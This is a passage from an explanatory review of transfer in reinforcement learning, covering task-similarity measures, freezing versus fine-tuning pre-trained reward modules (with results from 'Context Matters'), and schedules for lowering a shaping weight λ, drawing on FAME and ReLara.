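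Adding text helped on the oval but not consistently elsewhere. On the oval, the version with text relied entirely on the roundabout policy. When Capurso and colleagues ran the source policies there without further training, the intersection policy scored 13.6 and the roundabout policy 10.7. The difference is small compared with the variation between episodes, and a higher-scoring policy isn't necessarily a better source for transfer. Still, the scores provide no evidence that FAST picked the best source.

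Similarity is most misleading when two tasks look alike but require different behaviour. For example, a corridor looks the same whether its goal is on the left or the right. A task description can help, but only if the comparison gives the goal enough weight, and FARM's routing rule could let the radio channel outweigh the objective. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, whereas Ahn and colleagues found that transfer harmed "Push" tasks more than transfer from them harmed other tasks. A single score for two tasks also leaves out the learning algorithm, even though transfer harmed PPO more than soft actor-critic.

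Sun and colleagues define a more relevant distance between tasks, based on the difference between their optimal values or policies. But the designer has to solve the new task before calculating it. The distance can also be the wrong measure for a reward module. In the rewired corridor, the optimal policies before and after the change are opposites, but a reward for reaching the goal cell is equally correct in both cases.

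### How much data it takes to improve on a frozen module

Once a designer has picked a module, whether to freeze it partly depends on how much data the target task provides. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, studied this with simulated users who taught a robot arm how to carry objects. The reward depended on features such as the arm's distance from a stove, and the importance of each feature varied with context. For example, distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off.

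They trained a small network for each feature to adjust its value for the context, producing a "calibrated feature". Each network learned from 100 comparisons in which the user picked which of two states better respected that feature. To learn a new user's priorities, the robot then asked which of two states the user preferred overall and fitted one weight per calibrated feature. The baseline learned a shared representation from up to 50 training rewards.

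The table shows how often each learned reward ranked pairs of states correctly when context affected all three features. The scores are averages over ten new rewards and six seeds.

| Object carried | Calibrated, 5 queries | Best baseline, 5 queries | Calibrated, 10 queries | Best baseline, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
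| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested both methods with the learned representation frozen and with it fine-tuned on the new preferences. Freezing consistently worked better for the calibrated features, especially with few queries. For the baseline, the two options performed about equally well with 5 to 10 queries, but fine-tuning did better with more data.

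The number of parameters probably explains much of this. With the calibrated features frozen, the robot learns only three weights. Fine-tuning would also adjust the nearly 9,000 parameters in the three feature networks, and five answers provide very little information about how to change them. The baseline's representation was less well suited to the new rewards, so fine-tuning could improve it more once there was enough data. CenRA's updated reward agent, which beat the frozen one in every domain, also had plenty of target data.

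The experiment's setup favoured freezing, because the simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of the true calibrated features. Real users may disagree about the features themselves. In a study with 12 people, six described the same general rule for how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and the other six gave more specific variants. One participant wanted the arm to stay away from the stove even when it was off. A frozen feature learned from someone else would get this wrong, and changing the weights could not fix it. The experiment with simulated users also measured only how well the rewards ranked states, without training any policies on them.

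### Reducing the guidance over time

A designer can also use the module early in training and then lower its weight λ. This should keep the early benefit while limiting how long an incorrect reward can skew the policy.

In the original corridor, the frozen bonus makes the old goal more attractive than the new one whenever λ is above 0.405. If λ starts at 0.5 and halves every 50,000 steps, it falls below that level after about 15,000 steps. If it starts at 1, this takes about 65,000 steps. The optimal policy is then correct again, but the agent still has to find the new goal, and it has spent much of its training at the old one.

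Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy at any fixed λ, but a λ that changes during an episode can break the guarantee. Suppose the agent receives λₜ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] at step t. The potential of s′ is added with weight λₜ and subtracted one step later with the smaller weight λₜ₊₁, which leaves

γ(λₜ − λₜ₊₁)Φ(s′).

The agent therefore still receives a small bonus for visiting states with a high potential. Changing the weight λ only between episodes avoids this. Putting λ inside the potential also works, because the guarantee also covers potentials that change over time.

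There appears to be no published test of gradually lowering λ for a pre-trained reward model. ReLara's returns fell when Ma and colleagues switched off its bonus halfway through training, so removing good guidance too early can hurt performance. They did not test a gradual reduction, which might do less harm.

The closest evidence on reducing guidance comes from FAME, which used its old policy to guide the new one temporarily in the simplified Atari games. During a warm-up period, the training loss penalised the new policy for departing from the old one's choices. Sun and colleagues varied this period from 2% of each task's training to all of it. They argue that prolonged guidance holds the new policy back once it could outperform the old one.

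Their results support this for only one of the three games. The final score on Breakout was 14.5 with guidance for 10% of training and 11.8 with guidance throughout, a difference of about three standard errors. On Space Invaders and Freeway, guidance throughout gave the highest average score, but its lead over the 10% setting was within the noise. Forward transfer was also about the same for the two settings, at 0.16 and 0.17. The best time to withdraw guidance therefore seems to depend on the task, and a fixed schedule for λ could remove a good module too early or a bad one too late.
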